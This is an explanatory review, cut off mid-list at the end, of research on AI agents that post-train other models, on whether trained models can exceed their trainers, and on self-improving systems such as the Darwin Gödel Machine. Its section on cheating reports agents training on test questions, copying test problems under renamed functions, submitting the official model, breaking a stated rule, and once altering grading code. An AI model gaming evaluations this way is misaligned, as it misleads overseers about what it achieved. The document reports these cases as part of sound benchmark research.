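*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents run the whole training job. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or advice on method. It may not train on the test questions, change the code that grades the answers or submit a different model. A language model checks for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

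There are four pretrained models, with 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests, which makes 28 combinations. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), health advice, creative writing and function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly formatted command for a program.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions. At the start, Gemma failed all 20 that Opus tested it on. Opus found a public set of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after almost six hours. Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and tracked down a missing configuration file. A final version, trained on 30,000 examples, got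 37.3% of the functions right. The whole run took 9 hours 20 minutes, and using Opus cost $4.62.

### What the score measures

The overall score is a weighted average:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1/(*o*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the average score on test *i* of the four models the agent trained, *b*ᵢ is the average for the untrained models, and *o*ᵢ is the average for the official versions, which the models' developers post-trained. Under these weights, matching the official versions on any one test adds about 6.2 points. The untrained models score 7.5 overall and the official versions 51.1.

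The best agent in the first results, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2. About a third of its gain over the untrained models came from function calling, where the average score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another quarter came from GPQA, where the average score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. GPQA is multiple choice and random guessing scores 25%, so this gain probably came more from the models learning to give a valid answer than from learning science.

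Rank and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a few worked examples in their prompts, in a plainer format. These models scored 18.1. When function calling is excluded, the models that Opus 4.6 trained did slightly worse overall than the untrained models with examples. So most of what the first agents achieved was fairly basic elicitation.

The agents were also conservative about method. All of them relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers and spent their effort on the data and settings. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Many agents stopped well before their ten hours were up.

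On a few narrow targets, agents nevertheless trained models that beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91%, compared with 84% for its official version. Google's model had to chat, write code and handle many languages, while the agent only had to train for one test. The result shows that an agent can specialise a model well with little compute, but not that it could replace the team that made the official version.

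### How the agents cheated

GPT-5.1 Codex Max also broke the rules on function calling. The part of the test's public dataset labelled "train" contains the test questions, and the agent trained three of the four models on it. The agent may have been misled by the label. Since the checker resets the scores of the runs it catches, the 89% presumably came from a clean run, but the agent averaged only 30.8% on function calling.

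Other violations are harder to excuse:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. A comment in its code stated that the purpose was to overfit to the test.
- Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test into its training data. In one case it added "_custom" to the function names and left everything else the same.
- Kimi K2.5 failed repeatedly to train a Qwen model, then submitted the official version. It explained this in a note in its script.
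- GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see.

In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent had even altered the marking code to raise its score.

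Some cases are closer to ordinary practice. Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions the model it was training got wrong, then wrote training examples for those weaknesses. This would be good work for a human developer using a separate practice set, but these questions came from the test itself, so the score no longer showed how the model would handle new questions.

An audit of the later agents in the study found 23 cases of contaminated training data. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, because the highest-scoring agent also had the most violations. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with a score of 21.6 and had no violations.

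### Better tools and better-trained agents

Some later progress came from the tools around the designer model. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned the habits of experienced engineers into rules and ready-made scripts. The agent must check that its examples match the format of the test, make a small trial run before a full one, and read 15 random answers after each round. It must then decide whether the main fault lies in the data, the training or the prompt format, and log its conclusion.

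With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, these tools raised the score from 23.2 to 26.9. However, GPT-5.4 had scored 20.2 in the first PostTrainBench results, which used a different GPU from the H20 that Yu and colleagues used. The change of set-up therefore made almost as much difference as the tools. The tools also depend on each other. On one of the four models, the agent scored 32.6 with all of them, 26.7 with none, and 20.2 with all but the training scripts.

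*TrainExplorer* (2026) addresses the agents' tendency to choose a method at the start and then only adjust it. A planning agent first searches a library of more than 300 research papers for methods that suit the task. A second agent proposes a change, a third carries it out and a fourth analyses the result. Each round changes only one part of the process, so the agents can tell what raised or lowered the score.

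TrainExplorer scored 39.0 with the open model GLM-5.2. The same model scored 31.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2 in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. The comparison with Claude Code is better evidence about the method because the designer model is the same. The 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is small, given that repeated runs of the agents in the first PostTrainBench results typically varied by one to four points.

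Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought anything much higher would require distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. Agents have now passed 30, but the gains remain uneven across tasks. TrainExplorer's models averaged 92.0% on function calling, above the official models' 85.0%, but only 11.4% on the AIME, where the official models averaged 29.2%.

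Another approach is to train the agent itself. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, taught open models to train other models:

1. A program collected datasets from recent research papers and an evaluation platform, and turned them into 281 tasks with automatic scoring.
2. Frontier models tried to train small models on these tasks, with guidance on common mistakes.
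3. Filters removed attempts that cheated, showed bad habits or failed to improve the small model.
4. Two Qwen models trained on the 324 sessions that remained.

The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 13.08 to 29.95 on PostTrainBench, and the smaller one, with 9 billion, improved from 7.72 to 16.46. Both filters on the quality of the attempts were important. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the larger model scored 53.3 with both filters, 30.7 with only the filter for good habits, and 26.1 with only the filter for results.

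Much of the improvement was in reliability. Before this training, the larger Qwen model completed a valid training run in 15 of the 28 combinations, and the model it produced beat the untrained one in 11. Afterwards, it completed a valid run in all 28, and the model it produced beat the untrained one in 26. It had learned to update all of a target's weights instead of training a small add-on, and to set up the token that ends an answer. Without that token, a target may keep writing until it reaches its length limit.

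The Qwen model's training data also left gaps in its abilities. The frontier models rarely made progress on very hard mathematics, so the filter removed most of those attempts, and the Qwen model remained weak at training for the AIME. It was also weak at training for creative writing, because large gains there often come from distilling a bigger model and the sessions it learned from contained no examples of this. Even so, it slightly outscored GLM-5.2, which Gao and colleagues describe as stronger than the models that produced the sessions. Filtering out those models' failures may have let the Qwen model do better than they usually did.

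These results come from different set-ups. PostTrainBench moved to version 1.1 in July 2026 to make cheating harder, and added further rules on the use of outside models in September. Gao and colleagues used version 1.1 with a less powerful GPU and with tools from Yu and colleagues. They also downloaded data in advance, including datasets that other agents had used in published runs, which gave their agents a shortlist of promising material.

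| Designer model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First version, Claude Code | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Version 1.1, Claude Code | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Version 1.1, Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Gao and colleagues' set-up | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B after RSI-Dojo | Gao and colleagues' set-up | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gao and colleagues' set-up | 36.4 |
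| None (official versions) | Developers' own training | 51.1 |

GLM-5.2 appears with three different scores, almost ten points apart, so small differences between rows mean little. DeepSeek scored high partly because it distilled a larger model into the target in 10 of its runs. The rules allow this if the larger model runs locally, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it.

Gao and colleagues did not have their trained model build its own successor, so the experiment does not show whether such gains would compound.

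### Searching for a better recipe

PostTrainBench limits how many attempts an agent has time for. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let language models test hundreds of ideas. Yang's thesis presents this work as a step towards AI-designed AI.

A model proposes a batch of ideas in ordinary language and writes the code for each. Another program finds free GPUs, runs the experiments and returns the results. In the next round, half of the new ideas combine earlier successes and half must differ from earlier ideas. The share that builds on successes grows over the ten rounds.

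The models worked on two problems. The first was to improve a reinforcement-learning program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The starting program reached 48.0% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a recipe that reached 69.4% in the same training time. The best student solution to the same problem in a Stanford course reached 68.8%.

Sonnet dropped two standard corrections, one that reweights the model's earlier answers and one that limits the size of each update, and then tuned the settings. This simplification was its main discovery and worked well in this particular set-up. Sonnet found its best version by round two. The 69.4% is the highest accuracy at any point in training, measured on the same questions that guided the search. With about 500 ideas to choose from, some of the gain is probably luck, and a fresh set of questions would give a fairer figure.

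The second problem was to train a small language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 by changing the architecture, tuning the settings and averaging the weights from different points in training. But the starting point was slow. The human record on the same hardware was 2.1 minutes, about nine times faster than Claude's result.

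Improvement is much harder from a better starting point. In *PACEvolve* (2026), an AI search started with a version of this task that took only 142.8 seconds. It cut this by less than 2%, to 140.2 seconds, partly by loading the data more efficiently and tuning settings.

Depending on the model and the problem, 59–96% of the models' ideas in Si and colleagues' search required changes to the algorithm, not just to settings. These changes often made results worse. GPT-5's algorithmic ideas for the second problem had an average loss of 3.89, compared with 3.26 for the starting program, although the best reached 3.17. A few proposals closely resembled research papers from the previous three months that the models had not looked up, which suggests that the models can produce the kind of ideas that researchers publish. Yang nevertheless concludes that the search does not yet find fundamentally new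 methods, and he did not test whether its recipes work for larger models or other data.

More searching did not reliably help either. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Si and colleagues also tried training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to have better ideas, using the experimental results as its reward. Its average idea improved, but its best idea, which matters more for discovery, did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

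### What AI companies report about themselves

The companies that build frontier models have far more compute than these research groups and report much more ambitious results. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic put the figure at under 1% in February and notes that its own models did the ratings.

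This kind of share is hard to interpret. Suppose it counts tasks, and a company's researchers carry out 100. If Claude then leads 35 extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, its share is 26%, even though the researchers have as much work as before. The share also doesn't measure how valuable the results were.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had developed an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

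The two claims can't be compared directly because Anthropic reports a share of its work, while OpenAI reports that a system has reached a certain level. Both companies measured themselves and have a commercial interest in appearing ahead.

Outside experts disagree about how much has changed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that developers have used models for years to help create the next generation, for example by writing code. He said that attempts to have AI systems train new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps, and points to Anthropic's data on how much of its research is done by AI. That data is good evidence that Claude is doing more of the work, but weaker evidence about leaps, which depend on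 what the work produces.

The published experiments fit Thickstun's description better. But they used small targets and modest budgets, and none of their results include GPT-6 Astra, so they can't rule out that the companies have achieved more internally.

### A higher score on a named test

In all of these experiments, people specified the capability in advance and supplied the test for it. The PostTrainBench agents had to raise one score, and the recipe search had to improve accuracy on mathematics problems or shorten a training run. RSI-Dojo trained its models only on attempts that had improved a given score. OpenAI's definition of its research intern likewise refers to well-defined tasks.

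An unspecified capability could still have appeared as a side effect, but the researchers would probably have missed it because PostTrainBench tests each finished model only on the ability the agent was trying to improve. Running each model on the other six tests would require no further training and would show whether, for example, training for function calling had made it better or worse at mathematics. Yang suggests rewarding ideas for being new and interesting as well as effective, but researchers would first need a reliable way to measure those qualities.

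## Whether the trained model gains abilities its trainer lacked

A target model can score higher after training and still do nothing that its designer couldn't do. There is a serious argument that this will always be true. Everything a designer model writes about the world comes from the data it was trained on, so a target trained only on that writing can at best match the designer.

In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) makes a similar argument about models trained on human text. People shaped language with the abilities they have, so learning to predict their writing should require only those abilities. He accepts that a model could outdo any one person by pooling what many people know, but he does not expect it to develop "alien" abilities, which no human has.

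### What the data-processing inequality rules out

The mathematical basis for the sceptical argument is the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the designer's training data and *Y* the text the designer writes. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *W*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. If the designer writes *Y* using only *X* and random choices, then

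*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

Suppose *W* is the result of a coin toss in 1950, and the designer's only evidence is a letter from a witness who was right 90% of the time. The designer could write a thousand essays about the toss, but a target trained on them could not be right more than 90% of the time. A designer also could not teach its target the name of a stranger's dog if its data gave no clue to the name.

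However, the inequality limits what *Y* could reveal to an observer with unlimited computing power, and it applies only when the target learns about *W* solely through *Y*. Real targets have limited computing power and often have other sources of information, so the inequality does not limit their test scores.

Limited computing power matters because a fact can be present in the data and still be hard to extract. For example, 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, so anyone who knows the number has all the information needed to find them. Most people would still find it useful to be told that they are 89 and 97. No known method could factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on today's computers. A designer that spent a long time working out facts that are hard to extract could teach its target a great deal without adding any information in the sense of the inequality.

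Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure what a learner with limited computing power can get from data. Among all programs *P* that run within the learner's time limit, they choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here *X* is the data the learner sees. The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data using the program. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure the learner can extract. The second term measures the part of the data that still looks random to the learner.

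Finzi and colleagues tested this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that change by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, but made no progress on rule 30, whose results they could not distinguish from random data. On rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving slowly as they learned more structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same computing power to run, so a designer can create much more learnable material with one calculation than with another of the same size.

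In a second experiment, the trained model comes closer to surpassing its trainer. A program generated a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow each other symbol, then used the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. A transformer had to predict the sequence while seeing only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the symbols it had already seen. The program had the whole table, so it never needed to estimate anything. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, in which the author may choose the killer first but the reader has to work out who it is.

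The target gained an ability that the source of its data lacked. However, the source was a very simple program, and people have long known how to estimate probabilities by counting. The experiment refutes the general claim that a learner can acquire only the abilities that produced its data, but it doesn't show that a language model can exceed a capable designer in this way.

Even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and others on the same games with the final position first. The second order was harder to predict because the model had to infer how the game had reached that position. After further training, the models trained on the second order were as good as the others at chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead. More epiplexity does not guarantee such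 gains, because it measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

### Information from outside the designer

A target can also learn from checkers, simulators and experiments. If these provide extra evidence *E*, the target learns from *Y* and *E* together, and *I*(*Y*, *E*; *W*) can be greater than *I*(*X*; *W*). Each piece of evidence may add little information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the target succeeds 1% of the time. Over many attempts, though, the target can still learn from these verdicts which of its methods work.

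The information a checker adds depends on where its verdicts come from. A laboratory measurement can supply a fact that was not in anyone's data. An answer key supplies what its writers knew, and a simulator supplies what its builders knew and assumed. A proof checker only applies fixed rules, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it, but a real model, whose computing power is limited, can learn a lot.

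Nolfi accepts that his limit does not apply to learning by trial and error, and cites AlphaZero, which found Go strategies that people had not known. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for a target that only imitates its designer's text, and much weaker for one that acts and gets feedback.

### Students that beat their teachers

A model trained only by imitation can still outperform its sources. Zhang and colleagues trained separate chess models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not surpass the best players in its data.

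The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. If *k* players contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator gives each move *y* in position *x* the average of their probabilities:

*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

If the model picks moves with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. To score higher than the best player, it has to favour its most probable moves. Developers make it do this by lowering a setting called the temperature.

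Suppose players find the right move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of ten different mistakes, each 6% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also finds the right move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move finds it every time. If half the players instead make the same mistake, that second model will make it every time.

Lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The largest benefits came in a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' games were also less varied, which left fewer errors to cancel out.

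Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform a single source whose errors are random. A target model could therefore surpass the one designer model that trained it. But the designer could usually get the same improvement by lowering its own temperature, so the target would have gained reliability rather than a new skill, much as in sharpening. The chess models formally reach the top of the scale because they exceed every player in their data, but Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it offers no evidence of solutions that human experts couldn't devise.

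A target can also outperform its teacher because it was more capable to begin with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which smaller or less trained models supervise larger ones. Suppose a weak model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 20% of them wrong. A larger model that can already tell praise from complaint may learn from these labels that it should sort reviews this way, and then do so correctly even where the weak model was wrong. But if the weak model's mistakes follow a pattern, such as treating every sarcastic review as positive, the larger model may learn them too.

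The paper's subtitle describes this as "eliciting strong capabilities with weak supervision", and elicitation seems the right place for it on the scale, because the target surpasses its teacher by using what it learned in pretraining. This is still valuable to a designer, which might train a target more capable than itself even if the designer can't do the task reliably.

Training on several tasks can also help a model outperform its trainers. Nolfi describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained one transformer to imitate agents that had each learned a different Atari game. The transformer beat some of those agents at the games they had learned, and he suggests that skills learned from one game helped with others.

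### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the evidence uses pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model succeeds in each independent attempt with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts:

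| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

A test with many attempts can therefore reveal elicitation that a test with one attempt would hide.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

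This means training made some problems harder for the model to solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but with 256 attempts it falls from nearly 100% to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, accuracy with one attempt similarly rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

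Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind an original model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems it had rarely solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass every test by guessing.

They also measured how well the original model could predict the trained model's answers, using perplexity. For an answer with *T* tokens, this is

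exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens))

where *x* is the problem and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Lower values mean that the answer is easier to predict. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the original model's own more predictable answers, and Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was already within the original model's range.

The perplexity comparison is the weakest part of the paper's case, because it covered only two problems and because an average over a whole answer can hide a rare but decisive step. If a 1,000-token answer depends on one token to which the original model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, even though the model would hardly ever produce it.

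By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of the same model before distillation, no matter how many attempts both were given. Copying is the lowest outcome on the scale, but it can extend a target's abilities further than reinforcement learning that only elicits abilities the target already has.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also supports elicitation in some cases. In its experiments, pretrained models had to begin their answers with a selected opening, or cue. With the cue, all four models started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy on MATH-500, and the training then added little for Qwen3-14B. The probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each token differed most near the start of the answer, and the differences fell sharply afterwards. Much of the benefit of training may therefore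 have come from learning how to begin an answer.

### Harder problems and longer training

The choice of test problems can decide the result. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only where the original model already does fairly well with many attempts. If the original model solves 95% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, training can raise that score by at most five percentage points, however much the model learns. A fair test needs problems that the original model almost never solves.

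Developing new abilities may also require longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) discusses the criticism that many studies stop reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after a few hundred steps, before new abilities have time to develop. NVIDIA says it showed with its method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), that more steps could extend the range of problems a model can reason through, although progress eventually plateaued. This is the company's own account, but it challenges any conclusion based only on short runs. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether much more training could take a model beyond its starting point.

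Longer runs can also fail. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a run in which scores on competitive programming problems suddenly dropped. Such runs use a penalty to keep the model close to a saved reference copy of itself. The researchers replaced the reference copy and reset the optimiser, which restored stability and let the model keep improving. A designer that left the settings unchanged might have mistaken the setback for the limit of what the model could learn.

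### Learning to combine skills

Yuan and colleagues tested for new abilities with functions that change strings of letters. Suppose that *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles every letter. Then *f* turns "cat" into "tac", and *g*(*f*("cat")) is "ttaacc". The researchers used an artificial task so that the model could not have seen the answers in pretraining. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The model learned the individual functions through ordinary next-token training.
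2. It then practised combinations of functions, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outputs.
3. The researchers tested it on combinations it had not practised.

Yuan and colleagues found that the model could compute unseen combinations, including chains of more than two functions, which it had never practised. The skill also carried over to a different task in which the model knew the individual operations but had never practised combining them. Next-token training on the same data did not have these effects.

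The model had to practise combining functions, because reinforcement learning on individual functions alone made it good at those but still unable to combine them. This helps explain the more negative results in *OMEGA* (2025), where models practised pairs of mathematical skills only separately. They often scored above 69% on the individual skills but almost always failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

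*Composition-RL* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary problems with checkable answers. The researchers joined pairs of problems so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. They then tested models on chains of three problems:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
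| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models made large gains on chains longer than those they had practised. But the smallest model could already solve 40% of the chains without practising pairs, so the gains are not evidence of a new ability. The results are consistent with the models learning to do something familiar more reliably.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts more directly with that of Yuan and colleagues. The researchers used chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. If the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains before reinforcement learning, it learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, the model did not improve with reinforcement learning, although it had the individual skills and practised on the longer chains.

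A likely reason is that a model that has never combined skills hardly ever solves a chain of three to five parts, so it gets too few rewards to learn from. If so, a designer could often start with easier combinations instead of the worked examples.

The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, (2 + 5) × (8 − 3) = 35 combines two separate calculations, while 2 × (5 + (8 − 3)) = 20 nests one calculation inside another. Models learned balanced expressions like the first before deeply nested ones, and continued to have trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in the second. An overall success rate would hide these differences. The models could still handle more numbers than they had trained on and some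 arrangements they hadn't seen.

### How familiar steps can make a new strategy

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for replacing symbols, so they knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining and could check every step it took. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

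The study also tested rejection sampling, in which the model trains on its own successful attempts. This helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Rejection sampling led the model to take many invalid shortcuts, whereas reinforcement learning concentrated the model's attempts on valid, reusable sequences of steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify circuits of logical operations. With 16 attempts, the trained model could find short, valid solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. It could also reuse its new sequences of steps with different variables, and in a type of problem that had never required them during training. They conclude that the original model has "weak procedural ingredients", which reinforcement learning builds into reliable strategies. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* similarly argues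 that models succeed on unfamiliar problems by recombining familiar steps.

A simple calculation shows how both sides of the dispute could be right. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete all 20 in 36% of attempts. Sceptics would be right that the original model could already perform every step, but it would not have produced the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts. On the scale, this is a new combination of known skills, as is Yuan and colleagues' result with strings. Such a combination goes well beyond the elicitation that Yue and colleagues measured.

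### Telling elicitation from a new ability

No test can prove that an ability was absent, because a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability. Researchers can only set an upper limit on how often the original model would have succeeded. If it fails in all of *n* independent attempts, its success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the limit is 0.3%. After 128, it is 2.3%, and a model with that success rate would succeed fairly often if given more attempts. The untrained model in the SOAR experiments did so on some of the hard problems.

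A convincing test would therefore use problems that the original model fails in many hundreds of attempts, and a checker that is hard to pass by guessing. Researchers would also give the original model simple help, such as worked examples, different temperatures and the kind of opening cue that worked for Qwen3-14B. If any of these closes most of the gap with the trained model, the training probably elicited an existing ability. If the gap remains, researchers can test whether the trained model uses its new method on kinds of problem it did not practise, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did. Success would suggest that the model learned a reusable skill rather than memorised answers.

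Researchers should report results for each problem as well as the average. If a model starts solving ten problems and stops solving ten others, its average score stays the same, so the average alone would not show any new abilities among the ten gains.

Showing that a target exceeds its designer also requires testing the designer on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts. The string experiments can't show this, because the functions that defined the task could already compute every answer. AlphaZero comes much closer to the top of the scale, because the rules that scored its games determined who had won but not how to play well.

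## What is missing for open-ended self-design

A target model that can do things its designer couldn't might also be a better designer. It could train the next model, which might be better still. For this process to be open-ended, the systems would have to redesign whatever does the designing.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Suppose that the observer has studied the first *t* products and tries to predict product number *T*, with an expected error of *ℓ*(*t*, *T*). The products are novel if there is always a later one that is harder to predict:

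for every *T* > *t* there is a *T*′ > *T* with *ℓ*(*t*, *T*′) > *ℓ*(*t*, *T*)

They are learnable if studying more of them always helps:

*ℓ*(*t*′, *T*) < *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

Random digits are not learnable, because seeing a million of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. The times table is learnable but soon stops being novel. Mathematics as a whole has so far remained both novel and learnable, at least to mathematicians. Because this definition of open-endedness depends on the observer, a system that people could no longer follow would stop being open-ended to them, even if it kept making discoveries.

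Self-design is a separate requirement from open-endedness. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li and colleagues) gives four conditions for it: the target system must have parts that can change, an AI process must propose the changes, tests must decide which versions survive, and the survivors must be able to start the next round. POET kept generating new obstacle courses but never edited its own rules, so it did not design itself. If a program rewrites itself to run twice as fast and then finds nothing else to change, it has designed itself but is not open-ended.

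### The main proposals

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this self-improvement could happen across a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, without requiring one program to rewrite itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that improvement could also come from better data or a better division of labour among many agents.

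Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a much stricter proposal, in which a machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected success. The machine starts with a formal description of its code, hardware, surroundings and goal. While it works, part of its program searches for such proofs. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher. As long as the starting description is correct, the machine will never make a change that only looks like an improvement.

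Useful changes to real AI systems hardly ever come with proof that they will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The effect of even this apparently helpful tool depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, proposed a route that does not require proofs in *AI-GAs* (2019). An "AI-generating algorithm" would produce general AI by learning how to do so. Clune divided the work into finding architectures, finding learning algorithms, and generating the environments to learn in. Since then, ASI-Arch has designed linear attention architectures, DiscoRL has found a learning rule, and OMNI-EPIC has generated environments, but each system does only one of the three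 jobs.

### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to develop, replaces proof with testing. It starts with one simple coding agent, built around a frozen language model, and keeps an archive of every working version. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent's test results lead to a proposal for one new feature, which the parent writes into its own code to create a new agent.
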